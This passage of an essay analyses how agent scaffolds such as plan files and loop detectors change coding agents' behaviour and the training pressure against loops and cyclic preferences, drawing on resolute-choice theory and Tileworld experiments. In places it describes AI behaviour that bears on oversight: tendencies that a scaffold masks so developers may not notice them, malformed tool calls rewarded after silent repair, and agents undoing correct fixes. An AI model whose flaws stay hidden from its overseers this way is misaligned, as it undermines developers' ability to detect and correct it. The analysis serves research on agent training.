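Stock messages that used the same rules as LivePlan but no second model produced between a quarter and two-fifths of its gain. The rest depended on advice from a more capable model, so much of the improvement may come from better ideas about the bug rather than steadier behavior. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found with LoopRoute that preventing repetition achieved less than letting a stronger model choose the next action.

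Timing still mattered, as the version that gave advice every five steps used the same stronger model but did more harm. On SWE-bench Pro, it caused 11 to 17 failures per model on tasks the agent had solved alone, compared with 2 to 7 for LivePlan. In one failure, the agent had just found the bug when the advisor wrongly concluded that it had not and sent it back to searching. By the next scheduled check, the agent had already decided to give up.

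The size of the gain is less certain than the ranking. Because an agent's results vary between runs, Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent twice and repeated the comparison on the tasks where both runs had the same outcome. LivePlan still came first, but its gains shrank to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points, about three-fifths of the original figures. Some shrinkage makes sense even if the effect is real, since the excluded tasks are borderline, and a little help is most likely to change the result on those.

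LivePlan also made the trajectories more orderly. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of runs containing a plan violation or an oscillation fell from 40.3% to 13.7%. LivePlan blocks exactly these actions, so a fall was almost guaranteed. One case is better evidence that order helped. DeepSeek-V3 had written an incomplete patch and kept building test scripts that failed. Without LivePlan, it continued until step 55 and failed. With LivePlan, the stagnation rule fired at step 22, and the advisor told the agent to leave the tests and inspect the main logic. The agent submitted a correct fix at step 33.

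### Whether keeping the plan is enough

Plan files rest on the assumption that an agent drifts because its plan is no longer in view. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested how much a plan influences a model after the model writes it. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, on household tasks in the text-based environment ALFWorld. Before the agent's second action, the scaffold prompted it to list each step it would take, such as going to a place, picking up an object and heating it.

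They call their method replay pairing. It works as follows:

1. The agent completes a run with the plan in its history. Before each action, the researchers record the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer of the model has computed from the text so far.
2. They build a second history with the same actions, observations and written reasoning, but without the request for a plan and the agent's answer.
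3. They feed the second history to the model and record its hidden state at the same points. They discard whatever action the model proposes, so the two histories stay matched.
4. They measure how far apart the two hidden states are.

The measure is

contrast = 1 − cos(*h*ᴬ, *h*ᴮ),

where *h*ᴬ is the hidden state with the plan and *h*ᴮ the one without it. The contrast is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Before the plan appeared, it was practically zero, as it should be for identical histories.

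Across 80 tasks and 15 layers, the average contrast fell by a factor of 4.1, from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. For a single pair of hidden states, those values would correspond to angles of about 57 and 27 degrees. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the contrast fell by a factor of 5.6 on 20 tasks. The drop was similar across the six types of household task, including those that needed longer plans.

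The measurement does not establish that the model forgets its plan after one action. The agent's written reasoning appears in both histories, so if it writes "next I need to heat the tomato" after its first action, that part of the plan enters the history that was supposed to lack it. The two hidden states then move closer together because both histories contain plan information. The histories also differ in length and structure, so inserting any text of the same length might have produced some of the initial contrast. Mehta and Datta say that separating these effects would require controls such as filler text and shuffled plans.

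Models that reason at length before acting make the problem worse, because they restate more of the plan. Removing the reasoning from only one history doesn't solve it. When Mehta and Datta tried this with a Llama-based reasoning model, the hidden states differed even before the plan existed.

In Qwen3-32B, another reasoning model, the contrast grew instead of falling and reached about 0.13 by the last measured actions. This result comes from only 15 tasks with longer trajectories, so it does not explain why the models differ, but it does show that plans don't always lose their influence after one step.

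Mehta and Datta also looked at 31 runs in which another model judged that the agent had departed from its plan. In 74% of them, the contrast dropped below 0.05 before the first departure. Averaged over all 31 runs, the drop came about four and a half steps earlier than the departure. This might mean that fading influence leads to drift, but the same pattern could appear if the two were unrelated, because the contrast fell quickly in general and so would often be low before a later event.

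A separate test measured success directly. The scaffold deleted old messages from the agent's history under several policies, with 150 runs for each:

| What the scaffold kept | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 85 | 56.7% |
| The standing instructions and the last four messages | 33 | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 31 | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 37 | 24.7% |

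Deleting the history led to 52 fewer successful runs, and preserving the plan recovered none of them. The small differences among the last three rows could easily be chance. Mehta and Datta no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they report no margins of error, and the policies left the agent with different amounts of text. These limitations matter little for the main comparison, between keeping and deleting the history, because that difference is large. In another experiment on 30 tasks, repeatedly inserting the plan changed the number of solved tasks by at most one.

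The plan probably failed to help because it lacked the information the agent needed later. The agent wrote it before its second action, when it had seen little of its surroundings. A plan to find a tomato and heat it does not record which cupboards were empty, so an agent that remembers only its last four messages may search them again. Mehta and Datta recommend that scaffolds preserve the wider state of the task, including constraints, important results and unfinished subgoals. Anthropic's files come closer to this than a plan alone, because they record what earlier sessions finished as well as what remains.

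### What still depends on the model

A good record can prevent a reversal without changing what the model would choose if asked afresh. Suppose the progress file records a decision to keep the settings in a plain file and not to move them without a new reason. The model's preferences among the three designs may still form a cycle, but the agent does not act on it. This works like the resolute choice described earlier, except that a text file holds the agent to its past decisions, and deleting the file removes the constraint.

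The model must still treat the entry as binding, but recognize when there is good enough reason to reopen the question. For example, if a test shows that the plain file loses data when two users save at once, following the old decision would be a mistake. Neither a feature list nor a stall counter can distinguish good reasons from bad ones by itself. An orchestrator can try, but it is usually a language model too and may have the same weaknesses.

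An agent's own reasoning can also lead it to reject correct outside advice. In one of LivePlan's failures, the advisor correctly identified all five parts of the fix and told MiniMax-M2.5 to start editing. The agent followed some of the advice, but later decided that one of its correct edits was wrong, undid it at step 56 and submitted an incomplete patch. It had fixed the same bug without LivePlan. Liu and colleagues attribute nearly all of LivePlan's harmful interventions to agents that could not carry out correct advice. They propose training models on trajectories that contain such interventions, rewarding them for following the guidance over the next steps as well as for fixing the bug.

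## The view that scaffolds weaken the pressure toward coherence

Suppose that during training an agent keeps rerunning a failing test until a loop detector interrupts it, after which the agent fixes the bug. The episode earns full reward, so the update reinforces the repeated test runs along with the fix.

The view that scaffolds weaken the pressure toward coherence generalizes from cases like this. If the scaffold limits how much loops and reversals hurt performance, they lower the reward only slightly, and a model may finish training with its tendencies toward them largely intact. Its developers may not notice these tendencies while the scaffold is in place.

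### How much a rescue reduces the pressure

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let *p* be the chance that an agent falls into a loop during a run. Language models compute probabilities from raw scores called logits, so let *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ)), where a higher logit θ makes loops more likely. If runs without a loop earn *N* on average and runs with one earn *L*, the expected reward is

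*J* = (1 − *p*)*N* + *pL*.

Raising θ slightly raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. Training moves θ in the direction that increases *J*, so the push against looping is

push = *p*(1 − *p*)(*N* − *L*).

The strength of the push depends on the reward gap, *N* − *L*, and on how often both kinds of run occur. If almost no runs loop, or almost all do, training provides little contrast between the two kinds.

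If *p* = 0.3 and the agent's success rate is 0.7 without a loop and 0.1 with one, the push is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.126. A success rate of 0.1 with a loop is not extreme, since Yu and colleagues' unaided agent also rarely succeeded once it had started repeating itself.

If a detector rescues 80% of looping runs, so that they succeed as often as if they had never looped, the success rate of looping runs rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the push falls to 0.025. In general, rescuing a share *r* of looping runs multiplies the push by 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.8, the same drop in looping takes about five times as many updates.

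Ending a looping run with zero reward, instead of rescuing it, raises the push from 0.126 to 0.147, because even the runs that would have escaped now fail. Keeping the rescue but subtracting a penalty for each refused call restores part of the push. If a looping run has five refused calls on average and the penalty is 0.02 per call, the push rises from 0.025 to 0.046. Restoring the full 0.126 would take a penalty of about 0.10 per call.

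Developers can also drop looping runs from the update. Only runs without a loop then affect θ, and each moves it by −*p* times its advantage. If the baseline is the average reward of the remaining runs, their advantages sum to zero, so the push is zero. If the baseline still includes the dropped runs, it is 0.52, so the remaining runs have an average advantage of 0.18 and the push is 0.038.

| Response to a loop | Average reward of looping runs | Push against looping |
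|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.126 |
| End the run with reward 0 | 0 | 0.147 |
| End the run with reward −1 | −1 | 0.357 |
| Rescue 80% of looping runs | 0.58 | 0.025 |
| Rescue 80% and charge for refused calls | 0.48 | 0.046 |
| Drop looping runs; baseline from the rest | Not used | 0 |
| Drop looping runs; baseline from all runs | Used only in the baseline | 0.038 |

A scaffold can therefore weaken or strengthen the pressure toward coherence, depending on what it does when it finds a loop. Weak interventions have little effect either way. For example, written warnings seldom helped Lee and Choi's agent, so a scaffold that only gave warnings would leave most of the reward gap in place.

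### Preferences that a plan keeps hidden

For preferences, the argument is stronger when the scaffold uses a plan instead of a detector. Suppose the agent with cyclic preferences about where to keep a program's settings follows a plan that chooses the plain file at the start. A second agent has no cycle in its preferences and likes the plain file best. The two agents write the same code and earn the same reward, so training has no basis for favoring the second.

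A loop detector does not prevent all of the loss, because a loop has to begin before the detector can fire. An agent that words each reversal differently may escape detection and bear the full loss. An explicit plan can prevent the first swap. If it does so in a fraction *h* of the runs in which the agent would otherwise go around the cycle, the pressure against the cycle falls to 1 − *h* of its original size.

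The plan has to settle the right question, however. Anthropic's feature list, for example, would leave this cycle exposed.

The hidden preference may still show up in the agent's reasoning. For example, the agent might write that a database would be safer and then keep the plain file because the plan requires it. If the run succeeds, the update reinforces both the remark and the decision to follow the plan. It does not compare this run with one in which the agent acted on the remark and lost time. If a developer later removes the plan, the agent may start rewriting the code.

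If scaffolds weaken the pressure toward coherence, they also weaken the argument that training turns capable systems into expected-utility maximizers, at least for preferences that a plan always settles. People who worry about such maximizers might welcome that, but an agent whose consistency depends on a file is hard to predict when the file is missing or wrong. The masking argument also assumes the model does not become more consistent about settings by learning from decisions the plan left open.

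### Repairs that end up in the reward

The closest experimental evidence concerns malformed tool calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arctic-SWE* that a scaffold often responds to such a call with a hint and lets the agent continue. If the run then succeeds, training reinforces the malformed call.

They tested this by training Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, repeatedly on the same 160 coding tasks. The model could already solve each task at least once in four attempts, so a sound training method should have reached and kept a high success rate. With a public recipe that did not penalize corrected calls, the success rate climbed to roughly 70% but collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks.

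Liu, Wang and colleagues then ended a run with zero reward if the agent made a duplicate call, used an invalid format or exhausted its budget. They also required it to submit its work explicitly. Success reached 74.5% before this version too began to collapse at the 42nd pass. The parser, which turns the model's text into a tool call, was still silently repairing some malformed text before the scaffold checked it. Once the scaffold also checked the raw text, training no longer collapsed, and success peaked at 87.3%.

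Such repairs are common in public training software. Liu, Wang and colleagues prepared 13 malformed turns and ran them through four frameworks. Three frameworks still executed a call in 8, 10 and 10 cases, and the fourth did so in 7 of the 10 cases that applied to it. One turn gave two values for the same parameter. The parsers kept the second, so the agent deleted a folder instead of listing its files.

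These results support the mechanism but do not measure its effect on loops. The stricter version changed several rules at once, and a malformed call is different from a pointless one. Technical faults in the training system also lowered the success rate, which rose above 93% after they were fixed. However, the two recipes that had collapsed did so again when the researchers reran them with those fixes.

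The same work shows that developers can keep a scaffold's rescues from affecting the reward. During evaluation, if the agent makes a duplicate call that changes no code, the scaffold replies with a note suggesting a different strategy. During training, it can instead end the run with a reward of 0 or −1, depending on the setup. In the main training run, the researchers turned off the duplicate and loop detectors, so a looping agent could use up its 100 turns and fail. This is the case in the first row of the table, where the pressure toward coherence is intact. Cursor, by contrast, trains in the scaffold its customers use, so any rescue there also affects the reward.

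### Leaving long runs out of training

Few training recipes discard runs because they contain a loop, but several discard runs that reach a limit, and many of those runs may contain loops. The practice comes from training models to reason at length. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a widely used training method, describes "overlong filtering", which excludes answers cut off for length from the training update. Giving these answers a low reward could penalize sound reasoning just for being long, and filtering them out made training more stable.

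Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extends the idea to a coding agent trained from Qwen3-32B. Its "compact filtering" excludes from training any run that reaches the context, step or time limit. The main concern was that such runs can succeed by accident. An agent might fix the bug in its first ten steps, fail to realize it, and spend the rest of the run changing random files. If the tests still pass, an unfiltered update reinforces the random changes. In a comparison using Qwen3-14B, filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

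The filter therefore discards evidence both for and against looping. In the example above, nine in ten looping runs fail, so most of the discarded evidence is against looping. Together AI does not specify whether the ignored runs still count toward the baseline, and whether the push would be zero or 0.038 depends on this.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, warn against discarding overlong runs from the training data. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model to fix bugs and found that its overlong runs were often repetitive loops. Discarding these runs removes the examples from which the model could learn to avoid looping, and loops can then become more frequent as training continues. The researchers give no figures for the increase, so their evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison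 would be.

The formula alone does not predict an increase in looping, since a push of zero would leave it unchanged. The increase may occur because the filter removes only runs whose loops reach the limit. Runs in which the agent escapes a loop stay in the update, and if they succeed as often as other runs, looping appears harmless. If agents that persist with an approach both loop more and succeed more, training could even favor looping.

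In place of filtering, Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the number of steps beyond a threshold:

penalty = (steps − threshold) / (maximum − threshold).

If the threshold is 60 steps and the maximum is 100 (values chosen for illustration), an 80-step run loses 0.5 and a 100-step run loses 1. An agent that loops until the limit and fails ends with −1, and one that needs all 100 steps to succeed ends with 0.

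Experiments on single-answer reasoning tasks give mixed support to the warning. In *VL Norm* (2025), overlong filtering produced the longest answers of the methods compared on an arithmetic puzzle, probably because it did not penalize answers that were too long. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that filtering helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens but hurt at 32,000. This makes sense if a short limit cuts off many good answers, while a long one mainly cuts off answers that would have failed anyway.

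*Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, found that without filtering, the share of cut-off answers that were stuck in repetition rose during training. Penalizing these answers was therefore not enough to reduce their share, although the total number of repetitive answers may not have followed the same trend. The study concludes that filtering helps a model distinguish a finished answer from one the system cut off.

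Developers still use this practice for agents. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, ignores runs that produce too much text or exceed the limit on rounds, because such runs made training unstable. A developer may have good reason to accept weaker pressure against loops to keep training from collapsing.

### Charging for wasted calls

If reward depends only on the final answer, waste can increase even without a rescue. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), rewarding only correct answers raised the number of tool-call turns from 2.2 to 6.8 in a 7-billion-parameter model. Trained models made more calls than the researchers estimated a task could reasonably need. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on research questions. The agents could have skipped 68% of all calls without losing the evidence for their answers. In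 some runs, the agent was stuck in a repetition loop until it reached the call limit and had no chance to answer.

Several recipes therefore add a price. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, train a model that plans tool calls while another writes the answer. The reward is −1 if the format is invalid and otherwise

*R* = *R*(completeness) + *R*(repeat) + *R*(error).

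One term of the reward depends on a judging model that assesses whether the agent gathered enough information, and the other two penalize redundant and faulty calls. The planner trained with this reward scored 8 to 12% higher on completeness than a model trained on final answers, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty for redundant calls. *DeLoop* reports an experiment in which the only change to the reward was a penalty on each repeated call, which cut the share of tasks with loops from 57.3% to 15.0%.

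A loop penalty restores more of the training pressure against looping if it also applies to successful runs. *Long-MDR* (2026), a method for training research agents, applies its loop penalty only to failed runs but penalizes repeated searches even when the answer is correct. In the earlier example, suppose the total penalty for a looping run is 0.10. If it applies to every looping run, the pressure after a rescue is 0.046. If it applies only to failed ones, the pressure is 0.034, because the 58% of looping runs that now succeed receive no penalty. A penalty on failure therefore restores less pressure as the rescue becomes more effective.

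The price also has to be right. *ASTRA* (2026) compared three rewards for tasks made up of smaller subtasks. One was recall, the share of subtasks completed. Another was precision, the number completed per tool call. The third combined them:

*F*1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that completes all four subtasks in four calls scores 1. If it takes eight calls, precision falls to 0.5 and the combined score to 0.67, so the extra calls reduce the reward by a third. The agent used more and more turns until training collapsed when it was trained on recall alone, and sharply reduced its use of tools when it was trained on precision alone. The combined reward kept training stable. *CARE-PO* adds a floor to stop an agent from avoiding calls altogether.

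Penalizing length can also give an agent an incentive to fail early. An agent that breaks the format on its second turn loses almost no reward to the penalty, while one that attempts the task for a hundred turns and fails incurs the full penalty. Liu, Wang and colleagues give truncated and malformed runs a reward of −1 partly for this reason.

Other training recipes score individual tool calls. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has a small model judge whether each call was necessary and subtracts a penalty for each unnecessary one. *VideoTIR* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about long videos, gives each call its own advantage. If one run makes calls A, A, B and another makes only A, B, the redundant A gets a negative advantage even though both runs found the answer. This addresses the problem with trajectory-level scores.

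Most of these methods penalize repeated or unnecessary calls, but do little to discourage an agent from reversing a decision. Cursor comes closer by penalizing a model that creates to-do items and leaves them unfinished. But an agent could avoid that penalty and still repeat the settings cycle if it finished each rewrite before starting the next.

### Long tasks can reverse the effect

The calculation so far assumes one chance to loop per run. A long task offers many, and a detector that misses one loop in five will probably miss some of them. Suppose that a task has *n* points at which the agent loops with probability 0.3, that any loop the scaffold fails to rescue ruins the run, and that other runs succeed 70% of the time. With a rescue rate *r*, the push becomes

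push = 0.7*n*(1 − *r*)*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)*p*)^(*n*−1).

| Chances to loop | Push without a scaffold | Push with 80% rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.147 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.176 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.168 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.181 |

When an agent has seven or more chances to loop, the scaffold strengthens the pressure toward coherence. Without the scaffold, an agent with ten chances succeeds 2% of the time, so training has few successes to compare with the failures. With it, the agent succeeds 38% of the time, and its remaining failures often come from loops the detector missed. Both Liu, Wang and colleagues and Golubev and colleagues discard groups of runs that all earn the same reward, because those groups contain no information about which behavior was better.

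A scaffold that sometimes fails leaves some pressure toward coherence, and more of it on longer tasks. This is a serious difficulty for the view, because developers use scaffolds mainly for long tasks. But for loop detectors, the result depends on the same tendency causing every loop. If a detector always catches exact repetition but never catches thrashing, training puts pressure only on the thrashing. Similarly, a plan leaves pressure on the agent's preferences only if the agent sometimes departs from it.

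Penalizing wasted steps also creates pressure toward coherence, but a scaffold reduces this pressure too. With a penalty of 0.002 per step, a 50-step loop loses 0.10 in reward, while a loop that a detector stops after three steps loses 0.006. In a group where every run succeeds, dividing advantages by their standard deviation would magnify even this difference. But Cursor, Together AI, and Liu, Wang and colleagues leave out that division, so a small penalty has only a small effect in their recipes.

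### Learning from other runs and from recovery

When loops do lower reward, training on outcomes can remove them without a special penalty. *LiteResearcher* (2026) reports that a research agent stopped getting stuck in loops when trained only on whether its answers were correct. This fits the first row of the table.

In *K2-Horizon* (2026), however, reinforcement learning mostly changed what the loops looked like. After that stage, the largest model in this open-source family still looped in 11.6% of its attempts at command-line tasks. Within those loops, only 0.3% of consecutive turns repeated the same commands exactly, down from 61.8% earlier in training. Most repetition detectors would miss these loops. This change would be expected if training penalized only exact repetition, but the report does not attribute it to a detector.

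Fine-tuning on examples then reduced the loop rate below 1%. This pressure did not depend on a reward gap, since the model learned by imitation. A scaffold can still affect this stage if the examples come from its successful runs. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that some runs that passed every test contained long stretches of repetitive file reading, and that imitating them could severely degrade a model. The researchers removed any run with three identical actions in a row or at least twenty consecutive file reads. Dropping a looping run from imitation data prevents the model from copying it, whereas dropping a failed run from reinforcement learning removes a penalty.

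Training can also fail to correct a tendency that rarely appears in training runs. In *Athanor* (2026), an AI agent conducting training research noticed that a model's answers often got stuck in repetition when the model always chose the most probable next token. Training used random sampling, where only 2 to 7% of cut-off answers were repetition loops, so *p* in the formula was close to zero and there was almost no pressure against looping. The research agent then had the model generate a quarter of its training answers by always choosing the most probable token. A plan that prevents every reversal similarly keeps training from correcting the underlying tendency to reverse, and a developer could likewise remove the plan from some training runs.

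Finally, training on rescued runs may teach the model to recover from loops. Suppose the 80% rescue rate comes from the model's own response to a warning. The push toward responding well is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.029, slightly more than the push of 0.025 against entering the loop. Both approach zero as the rescue rate approaches 100%.

The benefit depends on which model makes the correction. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that agent training should update a model only on text it generated, because training on tool results would teach it to invent them. If a stronger model takes over, as in LoopRoute, the smaller model's text contains the loop but not the correction. If the smaller model corrects itself after a warning, training can reinforce that response. The model might then recover reliably when a detector warns it but still be likely to enter the loop.

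## The view that scaffolds teach models to rely on stable plans

Training may leave a model's cyclic preferences in place but still teach it to follow plans. When the coding agent keeps the plain file because its plan requires it, and the run succeeds, the update also reinforces opening the plan and following it. After many such runs, the model may habitually write, read and follow plans, and its behavior would then be steady whatever it preferred at a given moment.

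People who hold this view can accept that a plan hides cyclic preferences from training. They argue that rewards earned inside a scaffold train an agent to stick to its plans reliably, and that such an agent does not need better preferences.

An extension of the earlier model shows when this would happen. Let *h* be the chance that the agent keeps its plan when it is tempted to switch designs, and *c* the chance that it goes round the cycle if it does not. A run without the cycle earns *N* on average and a run with it earns *L*. If separate logits control *h* and *c*, then

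push toward keeping the plan = *h*(1 − *h*)*c*(*N* − *L*)

push against the cycle = (1 − *h*)*c*(1 − *c*)(*N* − *L*).

With the earlier reward gap of 0.6, the two pushes are:

| Keeps the plan (*h*) | Cycles otherwise (*c*) | Push toward keeping the plan | Push against the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.027 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.049 | 0.005 |

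Training most strongly favors keeping the plan when the agent's preferences are most likely to make it cycle. If the agent keeps its plan half the time and would otherwise cycle in nine runs out of ten, the push toward keeping the plan is five times the push against cycling. Both pushes shrink to zero as *h* approaches 1. A scaffold that blocked every departure from the plan would therefore teach the model neither to keep its plan nor to avoid cycling, because no departure would lower the reward.

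### Plans as commitments

The idea that plans can steady a limited agent is older than language models. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans that shape a person's later reasoning. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* illustrates this with someone who has to feed a family of four for a weekend. The plan includes pasta on Saturday and salad on Sunday, but not the exact weight of the cheese or the order in which things go into the cart. It creates new tasks, since the cook now needs the ingredients, and narrows the options, so the cook can ignore the music store while shopping for food.

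On this account, a plan commits the agent in a way that a prediction or a strong desire does not. The agent can then treat some questions as closed and save its limited time for the others. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent, which later researchers called IRMA. A filter removes options that conflict with the current plan before the agent compares them. A second component, the filter override, lets an option through if it looks important enough.

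Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world for testing such agents. As Cariani explains, their override reopened the question when

points for the alternative − points for the current goal > *v*.

If *v* is 20, an agent pursuing a goal worth 50 points ignores one worth 60 but stops to consider one worth 80. The agent may still decide to keep its original goal. Cariani therefore separates reconsideration, which reopens a question, from revision, which changes the plan. The test for reconsideration has to take much less computation than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate afresh each time.

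A coding agent has the same reason to limit deliberation, which uses up its context window. But that reason would apply equally to an agent with perfectly consistent preferences.

### Keeping a plan in a money pump

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan for a whole series of choices and carries it out, even at points where it would choose differently if it were starting from there. In *Connections*, McClennen describes the theory as a solution for agents whose way of evaluating options does not fit expected utility. Such agents easily run into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice in a series seems to suit the agent's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly.

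The agent in the money pump prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A and a dollar. It needs some way to pick a plan even though every option loses to another. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) discusses a rule that excludes an option only if the agent prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything the option beats. The rule excludes ending with A and less money, because keeping A for free is better and beats the same things, but it permits A, B and C.

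Suppose the agent plans to keep A. When the trader offers C for a cent, the agent refuses, even though it prefers C. It keeps its dollar however often the trader repeats the offer, whereas an agent that accepted every swap would have one cent left after thirty-three rounds. For the coding agent, A is the plain file, and keeping it avoids twenty-four steps per round.

Looking ahead would also have prevented this loss. An agent that knows it will receive exactly three offers can predict that it would accept the third, so that taking the second would lead back to A with three cents gone. It prefers to stop at C, having paid one cent. But Gustafsson describes another sequence that catches agents that reason this way. The agent again holds A, and the dealing ends as soon as it accepts an offer:

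1. Pay a cent and keep A.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

The agent predicts that it would accept the third offer, so refusing the second would leave it with C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept the second. Refusing the first would therefore leave it with B. It prefers A to B even after paying a cent, so it pays the cent for A, which it already had.

| How the agent chooses | Three swaps at a cent each | The sequence above |
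|---|---|---|
| One offer at a time | Has A, three cents poorer | Has C, no fee |
| By looking ahead | Has C, one cent poorer | Has A, one cent poorer |
| By keeping a plan to hold A | Has A, no fee | Has A, no fee |

The resolute agent does well in both cases, but its behavior at the third offer is hard to justify. It holds A and prefers C, which is free, and no more offers will follow, yet it keeps to a plan it no longer prefers. Gustafsson's arguments rely on decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options an agent can still reach affect which of them it is rational to choose. The resolute agent has to reject that principle and let a past decision count for its own sake, which critics of such policies call rule worship. Gustafsson also criticizes the structure of the preferences rather than any single choice, so on that view a plan that prevents the loss does not make the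 cyclic preferences rational.

McClennen's answer, as given in the chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, is that the agent must be able to defend the plan both when it adopts it and when it acts on it. The defense is that coordinating choices over time saves resources the agent values at both points. This works well for a coding agent at step 30 of 100. Even if it now favors a database, it still wants to finish, and a rewrite would take eight steps and leave the design open to another change of mind. The answer is much weaker at the trader's last offer, when the agent has nothing left to save.

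Another reply is that the agent no longer prefers the alternative once it has committed to a plan. On some accounts, a person who forms the intention to mow a lawn comes to want that more than anything else. Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, doubts that intentions reduce to desires and beliefs in this way. If they do, adopting a plan removes the cycle from the agent's preferences for as long as the plan lasts; otherwise the cycle remains. Cariani considers the dispute unimportant for designing an agent, since a designer can give plans a special role either way. It matters more for predicting what the model would do without the plan.

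Training can produce resolute behavior whether or not the agent has a good reason to keep its plans, because an update reinforces plan-keeping if it earned reward. The habit may therefore carry over to situations where keeping the plan is a mistake.

### When commitment pays

How often sticking to a plan is a mistake depends partly on how quickly the world changes. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this in a simplified Tileworld, a grid on which holes appear and disappear and an agent earns points by reaching them. They compared three policies. A cautious agent reconsidered its goal at every clock tick, a middling one after a fixed number of ticks, and a bold one, which Cariani would rather call stubborn, only after it had finished its current plan. As Cariani reports, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they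 wasted no time reconsidering, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

Schut and Wooldridge later located the crossover in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001). They gave each agent 25 trials of 15,000 steps and varied the world's rate of change from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent scored higher up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious agent scored higher beyond it. They then made each new plan take up to four steps. At four steps, the cautious agent's score suffered most, since it replanned before every move and so spent about four steps planning for each step it moved.

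In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack replicated and extended Kinny and Georgeff's work in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and could earn more by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. The experiment tested every combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was clearest at a rate of 20, but was too small to distinguish from chance in the slowest world and at a rate of 60.

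Pollack explains the rise and fall by two effects that both grow as the world changes faster. An agent that keeps reconsidering has less time to act, which favors commitment. But a committed agent also misses more opportunities, and each one matters more in a fast world, where the agent can complete only a few tasks. The two studies differ on whether a cautious agent ever outperforms a committed one, probably in part because thinking took no time in the condition where Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent did better.

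Schut and Wooldridge also tested an agent that set its own level of commitment. It kept its goal as long as

distance to the current hole < average distance to a random square / estimated number of new holes.

Suppose the current hole is six steps away and the average distance is ten. With one new hole since the last review, the right-hand side is ten, so the agent carries on. With two, it is five, so the agent reconsiders. This agent outscored both fixed policies at every rate of change when planning took no time. When planning took a long time, it scored about the same as the bold agent while making far fewer moves.

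A coding agent's knowledge changes with every test it runs, even though the files rarely change unless the agent changes them. A plan it wrote before opening most of the files may therefore soon be out of date. Schut and Wooldridge's agents did not have this problem because they could see the whole grid.

A larger gap separates these experiments from the argument about coherence. The Tileworld agents all preferred more points to fewer, a preference that cannot form a cycle, and the researchers programmed the agents' commitment to plans instead of training it. The gains came from saving time on deliberation, so the experiments support Bratman's case for plans more directly than McClennen's. They do not measure how much a plan helps an agent whose preferences conflict.

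### How inconsistency returns when the plan changes

An agent sometimes has to reconsider its plan because the world changes, and in many scaffolds the model itself does this. If the model's preferences form a cycle, they can affect the plan again at each review.

Gustafsson's discussion of naive choice shows how this happens. A naive agent surveys all the available plans and starts on an acceptable one, without considering whether it will later abandon that plan. In the money pump, it may plan to end up with B, so it buys C and then B. If the trader then offers A for another cent, the agent reviews its options. It can no longer keep the original A for free, so it can only keep B or buy A, and it prefers to buy A. The agent had an acceptable plan at every stage, but it has paid three cents to end up with A again.

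For a coding agent, a plan can slow this cycle without ending it. Suppose the agent has a limit of a hundred steps, reviews its design at steps 25, 50 and 75, and switches each time to a design it prefers to the current one. The three rewrites take twenty-four steps and bring it back to the plain file. With a single review at step 50, it spends only eight steps on rewriting. But Kinny and Georgeff found that agents should reconsider most often when their circumstances change quickly, so a plan gives the least protection in those conditions.

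The remedy depends on who decides that the plan may change, and on what grounds. Under Pollack and Ringuette's override, an agent that switched only to options scoring more than *v* points higher could never complete a cycle, as long as the scores stayed fixed and *v* was not negative. In a cycle of three options, the switches would raise the score by more than 3*v* in total, but the agent would end at the option it started with, whose score had not changed. The rule prevents cycles even if the model is inconsistent, because the scores are consistent. However, someone has to supply those scores, and there is no agreed score for a plain file.

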